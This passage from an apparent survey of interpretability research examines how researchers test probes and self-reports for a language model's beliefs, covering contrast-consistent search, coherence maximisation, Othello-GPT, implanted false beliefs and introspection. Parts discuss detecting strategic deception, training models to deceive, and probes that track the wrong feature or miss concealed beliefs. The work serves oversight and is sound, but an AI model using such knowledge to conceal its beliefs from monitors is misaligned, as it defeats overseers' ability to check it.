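Smith and colleagues also consider easier ways of getting labels. One is to look only for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but this still requires knowing what it believes. Another is to take labels from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They consider this sound for current models but doubt that it will remain a complete solution. Researchers can also train a model to deceive, though it may again be unclear whether the resulting model deceives strategically or only by reflex. Or they can train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues point out that this has often worked elsewhere in machine learning,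 but checking whether it has worked here would require examples of strategic deception with trustworthy labels.

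## Probes that replace labels with logical consistency

A probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the labels with a rule of logic: exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. If a model internally represents whether statements are true, that representation should follow the same rule, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to do so. Researchers could therefore search the activations for a direction along which statements and their negations get opposite readings. They wouldn't have to label any statement as true or false, so their own mistakes couldn't enter through the labels.

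### Contrast-consistent search

The method, called contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions without answer labels, such as "Are cats mammals?" A program writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so one version is right and the other is wrong. The language model processes both versions, and the program records the activation at the last token of each.

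These two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, the program subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Burns and colleagues hoped that the main remaining difference within each pair would be between a true answer and a false one.

A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. If $p_i^+$ is the number for the "Yes" version of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ the number for the "No" version, training adjusts the probe's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

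$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\underbrace{\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big)$$

The consistency term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy it perfectly, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless at least one of the numbers is close to 0. Some invented readings for a single question show why the loss needs both terms:

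| "Yes" version | "No" version | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. In the top row that gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means "yes" if high scores mark true answers. The loss doesn't determine whether they do, because a probe that gave 1 to every false answer and 0 to every true one would also have zero loss. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better score, which they could do only because they had the correct answers.

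"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested probes trained on logical consistency instead of labels. It used six models, none newer than 2022, and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages leave out one model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five models, the consistency probes were right 71.2% of the time, and probes trained on labels were right 83.7% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment so that they gave each answer equally often.

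Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the direct accuracy of UnifiedQA, one of the models, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to still represent the right answers while giving wrong ones. However, they noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered the direct accuracy.

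### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't single out truth. Take any rule $h$ that assigns each question 1 or 0, and a probe that gives $h(q)$ to the "Yes" version of question $q$ and $1-h(q)$ to the "No" version. Then

$$\big[h(q) - (1-(1-h(q)))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h(q),\,1-h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

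The confidence term is zero because either $h(q)$ or $1-h(q)$ is always 0. The rule $h$ could be "the right answer is yes" or "the question has an even number of letters".

Mara, an invented character, thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that spiders are insects. One probe tracks the truth of four statements, and another tracks Mara's opinion of them. Each pair of numbers gives a probe's readings for the "Yes" and "No" versions of a statement.

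| Statement | Truth probe | Mara probe | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Paris is in France | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Spiders are insects | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The probes agree only about Paris, and the loss can't tell them apart.

The four statements have eight readings. If each reading is 0 or 1, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations, and consistency rules out all but the $2^4 = 16$ with zero loss. The 240 it rules out include every case where a probe accepts both "Yes" and "No" for the same statement, as a probe that merely detected geography might. Only one of the remaining 16 matches the truth.

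Further rules of logic would remove some of the rivals. Ruling out two capitals for Australia would eliminate four more combinations, leaving 12. Burns and colleagues suggest that statements containing "and" could in principle show which end of the scale means "true". "A and B" is true only if both parts are, whereas a reversed truth probe would label it true if it labeled either part true. None of this excludes Mara, because her false beliefs are consistent with these rules. She believes Australia has only one capital, and she uses "and" correctly.

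Farquhar and colleagues don't put it this way, but their theorem gives a measurable form to Russell's objection that incompatible sets of propositions can be equally coherent. Here each set has a coherence score, and the scores are equal. A label for the Canberra statement would exclude Mara's set, but this works only if someone already knows the answer and Mara gets the question wrong.

The theorem doesn't show that a real probe would learn Mara's opinions. A linear probe can find a feature only if a weighted sum of the activation's numbers can recover it, and the activations might not encode the number of letters in a question at all. Training also tends to favour the most prominent of the features the probe could find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore needed experiments to find out whether that feature was usually truth.

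### What the probes learned instead

"Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery" (2023) took prompts asking whether a film review was positive and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. It then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search could tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting weights couldn't.

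Real datasets don't have "Banana" added to the end of each example, so Farquhar and colleagues also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes then predicted the opinion attributed to Alice and failed to classify the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the last word of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

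That explanation is harder to apply to a version in which Alice gives no opinion on the text being classified. The prompt shows her sorting other texts by topic and getting the answer wrong whenever the text describes a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answers that Alice would give about companies, but did fairly well on everything else. Two other methods that don't use labels mostly still gave the right answers. Probes trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer.

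Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar problems, even if they add more consistency rules. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people is useful to a language model, and those beliefs largely follow such rules. Burns had suggested that a model would have few features that follow the rules, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own view, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few.

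### Whether truth stands out

A defender of the method can accept the theorem but argue that truth is usually the most prominent consistent feature, so a probe will usually find it. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. Their probes sometimes did well after training on a single pair of texts. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews scored 71.8% on average across the datasets, so they had found something that very different tasks share.

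They also tried a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. It doesn't use consistency, yet it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. This supports the view that truth was prominent in those datasets, but it also suggests that the consistency term contributed little to the accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern, and the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than expected from their accuracies.

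If contrast-consistent search selects the most prominent difference between paired activations, it depends on truth being that difference once the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this as an unstated assumption of the method. It proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and subtracting the averages within each cluster, which should remove whatever all the "Banana" prompts have in common.

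Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, a paper at the AAAI conference, tested whether such probes respond to what a statement means. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". With "Yes" and "No" added to each, the probe gives four readings. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is high when it accepts or rejects both statements:

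$$\text{CI} = p(\text{safe, Yes})\cdot p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\cdot p(\text{harmful, No})$$

If the probe gives 0.92 and 0.14 to the two "Yes" versions and 0.08 and 0.86 to the two "No" versions, the index is the product of the "Yes" readings plus the product of the "No" readings, or 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20. If the probe gave 0.9 to both "Yes" versions and 0.1 to both "No" versions, the index would be 0.82.

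In some pairs, the statements differed by the word "not", which Sadiekh and colleagues replaced with the meaningless "ttt" as a control. In the larger models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the index differed by 0.322 on average between the versions with and without "not". It differed by only 0.073 between two ways of writing the pairs, so the index depended on more than sentence structure. But the probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy at only 28% of the layers in the larger models and 1.6% in the smaller ones.

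This is good evidence that the probes were sensitive to negation, but it doesn't show that truth was the prominent feature. A probe that detected which statements people approve of could score just as well. The index also doesn't depend on which side the probe accepts. A probe that accepted every harmful statement and rejected every safe one would have a perfect score of zero, just as Mara's probe had zero loss.

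### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, demand more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, works with a model's output probabilities instead of its activations, so it isn't a probe. But it also tries to find what the model takes to be true without using labels from people. It searches for labels that the model finds mutually predictable, which means that if the model sees all the other statements with their labels, it gives each remaining label a high probability. The score for a labelled set $D$ is

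$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled statements}\big) - I(D)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of statement $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The search typically begins with eight randomly labeled statements. At each step, the program picks a statement, gives it the label that the model rates as most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Later steps can correct earlier labels, which limits the effect of a bad start.

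Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and their reverses. Since a statement and its reverse can't have the same label, logic leaves four ways to label the set, and the choice among them depends on the model's existing concepts. The model can predict the label for correct code from the label for honesty, which favours the two labellings that give them the same label. What it has learned about harmlessness then favours the one in which both quoted statements are true.

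*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends this way of choosing. It treats the most coherent labels as the simplest by the model's own standards, and argues that a pretrained model sets the best available standard because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. This is a reason to expect good labels on subjects where the data are mostly right, but there is much less reason to expect them where most writers share an error, and such errors were the reason for giving up human labels.

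Wen and colleagues compared their method with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels, using models from Meta's Llama 3 family. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Coherence maximisation | Training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
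| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |
| Judging which of two blog posts a man wrote | not reported | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct labels) |

The method did better than human labels at choosing replies, but that result still depends on human opinion, because the correct answers in that test were the majority verdicts of four people. The blog posts are stronger evidence that the method found something in the model that human labellers couldn't have supplied. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's judgement of the posts, and people who tried the task were right only 60% of the time.

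The method failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without mentioning this preference. The model's labels were no better than guesses, because its judgment of poems didn't depend on whether they mentioned the sun. The method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar subject may not know whether the concept she wants is one of them.

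The logical rules mostly prevented collapse. Without them, when the task was to pick the better reply, the search almost always gave everything the same label, which is very predictable but useless. On questions about common misconceptions, removing the rules made the results only moderately worse.

### Harder tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, looked for the source of these high scores. A model is much less accurate without any labels than when its prompt contains many correctly labelled examples. Putting randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of that gap, depending on the dataset. A simple method that removed contradictions from the model's own answers and then used them as examples closed 83–100%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the model what kind of task it is doing.

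They also found a leak in the test of common misconceptions. A question in this test can have several false answers, and the consistency rule required two answers to have the same label whenever they did in the official answer key. If the model rated one answer as false with high confidence, the rule could determine the labels of others about which the model had no information. The rule therefore used part of the answer key, which the method was supposed to do without, so the score of 90.9% may be too high. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the choice between replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

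Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets are too easy, partly because they contain no feature more salient than truth. They tested contrast-consistent search and several other methods on harder datasets. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, they used a method that needs less compute, also feeds a model's answers back to it, and produces labels of similar accuracy.

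One dataset contained political claims, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked which claims were correct, the results of nearly every method matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. In another test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, whereas putting a solution in a different tense usually changed accuracy by less than two.

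Contrast-consistent search also did worse when all the maths solutions used in training were correct. Every "Yes" version is then true, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation should remove information about truth as well as about the word "Yes". The same should happen when all the solutions are incorrect, but performance did not drop in that case, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

They then mixed maths problems with political value judgements. A good method should give the political judgements readings near the middle of the scale, but the methods without labels were about as confident on politics as on maths. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, the method that feeds answers back ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, a set of labels that someone with those views would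 find perfectly coherent.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining many probes and adding labels from a much easier task (comparing the sizes of numbers). Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. When they tested detection of malicious computer commands, with 99% or 100% of the training examples safe, the best result came from a probe that used only the labelled number comparisons and ignored consistency. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with a smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75.

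These failures were visible because the datasets included the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that such answers won't be available where these methods would be most useful, such as in detecting illegal conduct by an AI that people wouldn't notice. A method that tracked the wrong feature could then keep producing confident, consistent readings, and nobody would know until it failed badly.

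## Test systems in which the right answer is known

Probes on ordinary language models are hard to check because the labels come from people and nobody knows the correct answers about the model's internal states. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a network on an invented world whose rules determine every fact, or by deliberately putting a belief into a model and then looking for it.

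### A network that sees only moves

Othello is a two-player board game on an eight-by-eight grid. Black and White take turns placing a disc, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each move was a single token for a square, such as C5 or E3. The model's only task was to predict the next move, and it received no description of the grid, the two colours or the flipping of discs.

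After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't simply memorised the games, since Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The moves and the rules determine the colour of every disc, so a short program can work out the board after any list of moves. These labels are better than an atlas's because what the program computes is always true of the game. The researcher also doesn't have to separate what is true from what experts believe, because nobody played the random games, so they contain no opinions about the board that a probe could detect instead.

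Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probes, small neural networks, misclassified 1.7% of squares, or roughly one square per board. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% of squares when trained on an untrained network's activations.

They then changed the activations until the probe's reading for one square flipped from, say, white to black, and checked whether the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Editing one layer wasn't enough. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, so they repeated the edit at each later layer.

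The score compares the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of moves that the network rates most likely. If the board allows eight moves and one of the network's top eight is illegal, the network has also missed a legal one, which makes two errors. On 1,000 boards that could occur in real play, the network's predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors per board, or about one wrong move for every 17 boards. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered boards.

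They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This result is more impressive because the network couldn't have learned from its training data which moves usually follow such a board. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the interventions confirm that the represented board has a causal role in the predictions.

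The researcher can check separately whether the network's state matches the real board and whether the probe reads that state accurately. The program gives the real board, and the interventions test whether the pattern the probe picks out functions as a board inside the network. She avoids Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge because the list of legal moves and the network's predictions don't come from the probe.

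### Black or white, mine or yours

In the original experiment, linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by whether it was black or white.

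| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Some simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $s$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

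$$c = m \cdot s$$

A "mine" disc is therefore black on Black's turn and white on White's. If the activations contain $m$ and $s$ as separate directions, a linear probe can compute any weighted sum of them, but it can't recover the colour because that requires multiplying them. A probe that is itself a neural network can multiply them, and the successful colour probes probably did this. They would then have needed to be nonlinear because they were trained to predict colour, even though the network represented $m$ and $s$ linearly.

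The network has to predict Othello moves for both sides in turn. Describing the discs as "mine" and "yours" makes the rules for a legal move the same for both players, so this description is more useful than black and white, which *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out is how people usually picture the board.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, or remove one by adding the "empty" direction. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

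The researcher's concepts clearly shaped the interpretation here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this is unavoidable because human theory enters at every stage, from framing the problem to interpreting the result. But researchers can still get results they didn't expect. A linear probe for black and white could have worked, but it didn't. The network's activations limited which descriptions would succeed, even though a person had to think of the successful one. This is less reassuring for a large language model, where nobody has a short list of candidate concepts to try.

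### Other networks and other rules

The result may have been peculiar to one small network, or to probing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven kinds of model, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. On human championship games, of which there were far fewer, two-move error rates were between 21.9% and 37.2%.

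Yuan and Søgaard also distrusted probes, because a probe can rely on a spurious correlation and doesn't show how the network organizes its information as a whole. They looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's for the same game. They report that the models' board features were highly similar, and that matching them without any paired examples was up to 99% accurate. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes. It shows that very different networks learn something in common. But networks trained on the same lists of moves could share a mistake, so similarity alone wouldn't show that they had all learned the board correctly.

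In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two games with different rules, which is closer to how ordinary language models learn from both textbooks and novels. In one variant of Othello, for example, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs in a line. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards, so both boards are correct answers until a later move shows which game is being played.

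A network that learned two games represented both boards in much the same way. Chawla and colleagues could change the represented board in one game using a probe trained on the other, almost as effectively as with the game's own probe. They also found a mechanism in the middle layers that represented which game was being played, and could steer it to change which rules the network applied to an ambiguous list of moves. A researcher who knew only one of the games might have mistaken a correct reading of the other game's board for an error.

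### Whether success implies a correct model of the world

No program exists to check most of what large models learn, so it would help if their success were itself evidence that they represent the world correctly. A well-known argument in the philosophy of science treats the success of theories as evidence in this way. Hilary Putnam, before he rejected the correspondence theory of truth, wrote that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons didn't exist, or behaved nothing like our theories describe, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that the theories kept making accurate new predictions.

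Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this no-miracles argument to neural networks. Like a theory, a network condenses a large amount of data and predicts new cases. If its internal states didn't correspond at least roughly to things in the world, its success on new cases would be a miracle. They conclude that the states of successful networks probably represent such things, and that what the networks have learned is approximately true.

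They then apply the same argument to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, it would be a coincidence if the explanation weren't roughly right. In the terms used for probes, the first use of the argument supports the claim that the state is true, and the second supports the claim that it has been read accurately.

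One objection is that success is weak evidence if correct models are rare to begin with. Suppose that 95% of networks with a correct model of some subject pass a test, and only 5% of those with a wrong model do. If one network in 100 has a correct model, the probability that a network which passes has one is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version of the argument that avoids this base-rate fallacy. But any version needs a reason to think that wrong models rarely succeed, and experiments can test this.

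*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, uses street navigation, where the correct map is known. They trained networks on sequences of turns through a city's streets and asked them for routes between pairs of places that hadn't occurred together in training. To test whether a network had learned the street map, they used a principle from formal language theory. If two routes end at the same corner, the same turns are possible after both, so a network with the right map should accept the same continuations after either route.

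One network, trained on random walks, scored 100% on a measure of this when the test covered only the next turn. A network that nearly always gets the next turn right will pass such a test almost automatically. The score fell to 50% when the test used the full set of longer continuations needed to tell places apart. The network could therefore give legal directions at each turn without having a consistent map of the city.

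Vafa and colleagues then ran a detour test on the Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, replacing some of a network's moves with other legal moves. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship network had done fairly well by the usual standard, with about 95% of its top predictions legal. The best neural-network probes of it had got about 9% of squares wrong, or around six per board.

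Vafa and colleagues later trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation.

A defender of the no-miracles argument can reply that these networks weren't successful in the relevant sense, because they failed on new kinds of case. This seems right, and the argument does work for the network trained on random Othello games, which passed the detour test. But the reply makes the argument much harder to use. Vafa and colleagues could design revealing tests because they had the street map and the rules of Othello. Someone who wants to infer from a model's success that it understands a poorly known subject has no equivalent, and may not know which new cases to test.

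Results from Othello also weaken the second use of the argument, on explanations. If the network works out legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. They suggest that the network may use shortcuts late in the game, when almost any empty square is a legal move. Changing the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network was evidently using the board, perhaps along with other information.

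### Beliefs implanted on purpose

The Othello program supplies the facts about the board, but the researcher still has to discover the network's state. To control that state as well, she can try to give a model a particular false belief. An accurate probe should then label that belief "represented as true", even though everyone knows it is false. This would distinguish it from a probe that tracks the facts or popular opinion.

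Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, another language model wrote documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained the Llama model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also put a persuasive description of the claim in the prompt, and edited the model's weights directly.

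The researchers first tested whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it, such as when writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The models trained on documents usually kept the belief, except for some of the most absurd claims. The prompted models used the claim in their work but often gave it up when challenged. Direct editing worked poorly in all of these tests.

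Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted an implant as successful when the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. On this measure, both the models trained on documents and the prompted models did well on all but the most absurd claims. The standard probe therefore mostly failed to distinguish beliefs that survived an argument from those that the model dropped, a difference that resembles the one between belief and acceptance.

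In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated the false claims from true statements. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about events before then.

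Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model secretly disbelieved the claims that the probes detected. They found that one of these probes used features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The generated documents also contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have been detecting how the model had learned a claim, regardless of whether the model believed it.

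The main difficulty with using these implants to test probes is that the researcher knows which documents the model read, but not what it came to believe. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It's unclear what a perfect probe should show in that case. The test could also be circular, because Slocum and colleagues count probe readings as one of three measures of how deeply a model holds a belief. That is reasonable for their purpose, but anyone using the implanted beliefs to validate a probe would have to decide from behaviour alone which beliefs the model had adopted.

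Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in tags, then tested it on claims it hadn't seen. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tags as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. But these beliefs gave way under pressure more easily than beliefs implanted by training on documents about a single claim.

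They also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They reasoned that if a model repeats a claim it represents as false, words such as "false" and "wrong" should show up in its activations even if it never writes them. These words were prominent when the original model read a false claim in the tags, but not when the trained model did.

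This result calls for some caution because the trained model also showed fewer signs of falsity than the original for false statements outside the tags, so the training may have partly weakened the signal. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the measured rate of belief, but they note that it also made the measure less trustworthy, because they had trained the model to do well on it.

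### Calibrating the first thermometers

The philosopher Hasok Chang studied a similar difficulty in *Inventing Temperature*, his 2004 history of the thermometer. A mercury thermometer measures temperature by how much the mercury expands. To check that mercury expands evenly with temperature, someone would need to measure the temperature at each point with a thermometer they already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for "law", because the measurement relies on a law that nobody can test without already having a way to make the measurement.

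Marking the levels for freezing and boiling water doesn't solve the problem. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces Chang's comparison of thermometers filled with three different liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers agree at their two calibration points, but halfway up the mercury scale the water thermometer reads 24 degrees lower. Two probes could likewise agree on every settled fact used to train them but differ on the disputed claims a researcher wants to know about.

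Chang calls his answer epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, inquiry starts from an imperfect position and uses its results to correct that starting point. People first judged heat by touch. They had reason to take an early thermometer seriously because it mostly rose in things that felt hotter. But it was more consistent than touch, so they could use it to correct touch, for example when the same lukewarm water felt hot to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. Better thermometers later corrected the early ones. No stage needed a perfect standard. NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature* indicates that Chang presents this as an account of how science makes progress, not of how it justifies its beliefs from the ground up.

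Researchers have begun to correct probes much as instrument makers used the faults of one thermometer to design the next. When linear probes for black and white failed, researchers found better labels. The standard truth probe fails to tell firm beliefs from fragile ones, and that failure could likewise lead to a better probe.

We don't know how far this calibration carries over to a large model's ordinary beliefs. A probe's weights fit only the network it was trained on, so an Othello probe can't read a Llama model. The Othello results might still give us confidence in the method of training a probe and then testing it by intervention. But Othello-GPT had to represent little besides one board, while a language model also represents what various people believe and what is true in stories. The networks that learned two games are slightly closer to a language model in this respect, and it is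 encouraging that probes still worked on them.

With implanted beliefs, the researcher can test the same probe on the same model, so the result has to generalize less. But the implanted beliefs may not be typical. They seem most like natural knowledge when they concern recent events the model knew little about, and least like it when they contradict basic science. A probe that passes on recent events may still fail on the model's most firmly established beliefs, which are also the hardest for an experimenter to replace.

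The history of thermometers suggests that a new instrument is hardest to check when its range does not overlap with that of a trusted one. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns, which were far too hot for mercury thermometers, by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but NYU's notes record Chang's judgement that none of these was, on its own, better established than Wedgwood's. Probes face the same problem with a belief that a model has learned to conceal, because the experimenter did not implant the belief and cannot rely on the model's behaviour to reveal it.

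## Self-reports checked against activations

A researcher can test a self-report much as she tests a probe, by controlling the state it is supposed to describe. She changes a model's activations, asks the model about its own processing, and compares the answer with the change she made. First, she needs to decide what a report must do to count as evidence about a state.

### What makes a report evidence

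A model asked what it is may answer that it is a transformer-based language model. This is true, but the model learned that answer in training and would probably give it whatever was going on in its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses this example to show that a report needs grounding as well as accuracy. Without grounding, a report is equally likely whether or not the state is present, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no more evidence than Roxanne's ten matches.

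Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. They concluded that Gemini was most likely imitating the way people describe their writing.

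Their other example, in which Gemini estimates its own temperature, passes the test. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token, and the model has no direct access to it. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising, so the setting was probably low. (At a high temperature, the same prompt didn't produce an accurate report.) Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report.

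Anyone who can read the text could make the same inference. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), temperature reports in later experiments followed the style of the text instead of the actual setting, and a different model did just as well when it read the same text. An auditor who already has the transcript therefore learns nothing more from such a report.

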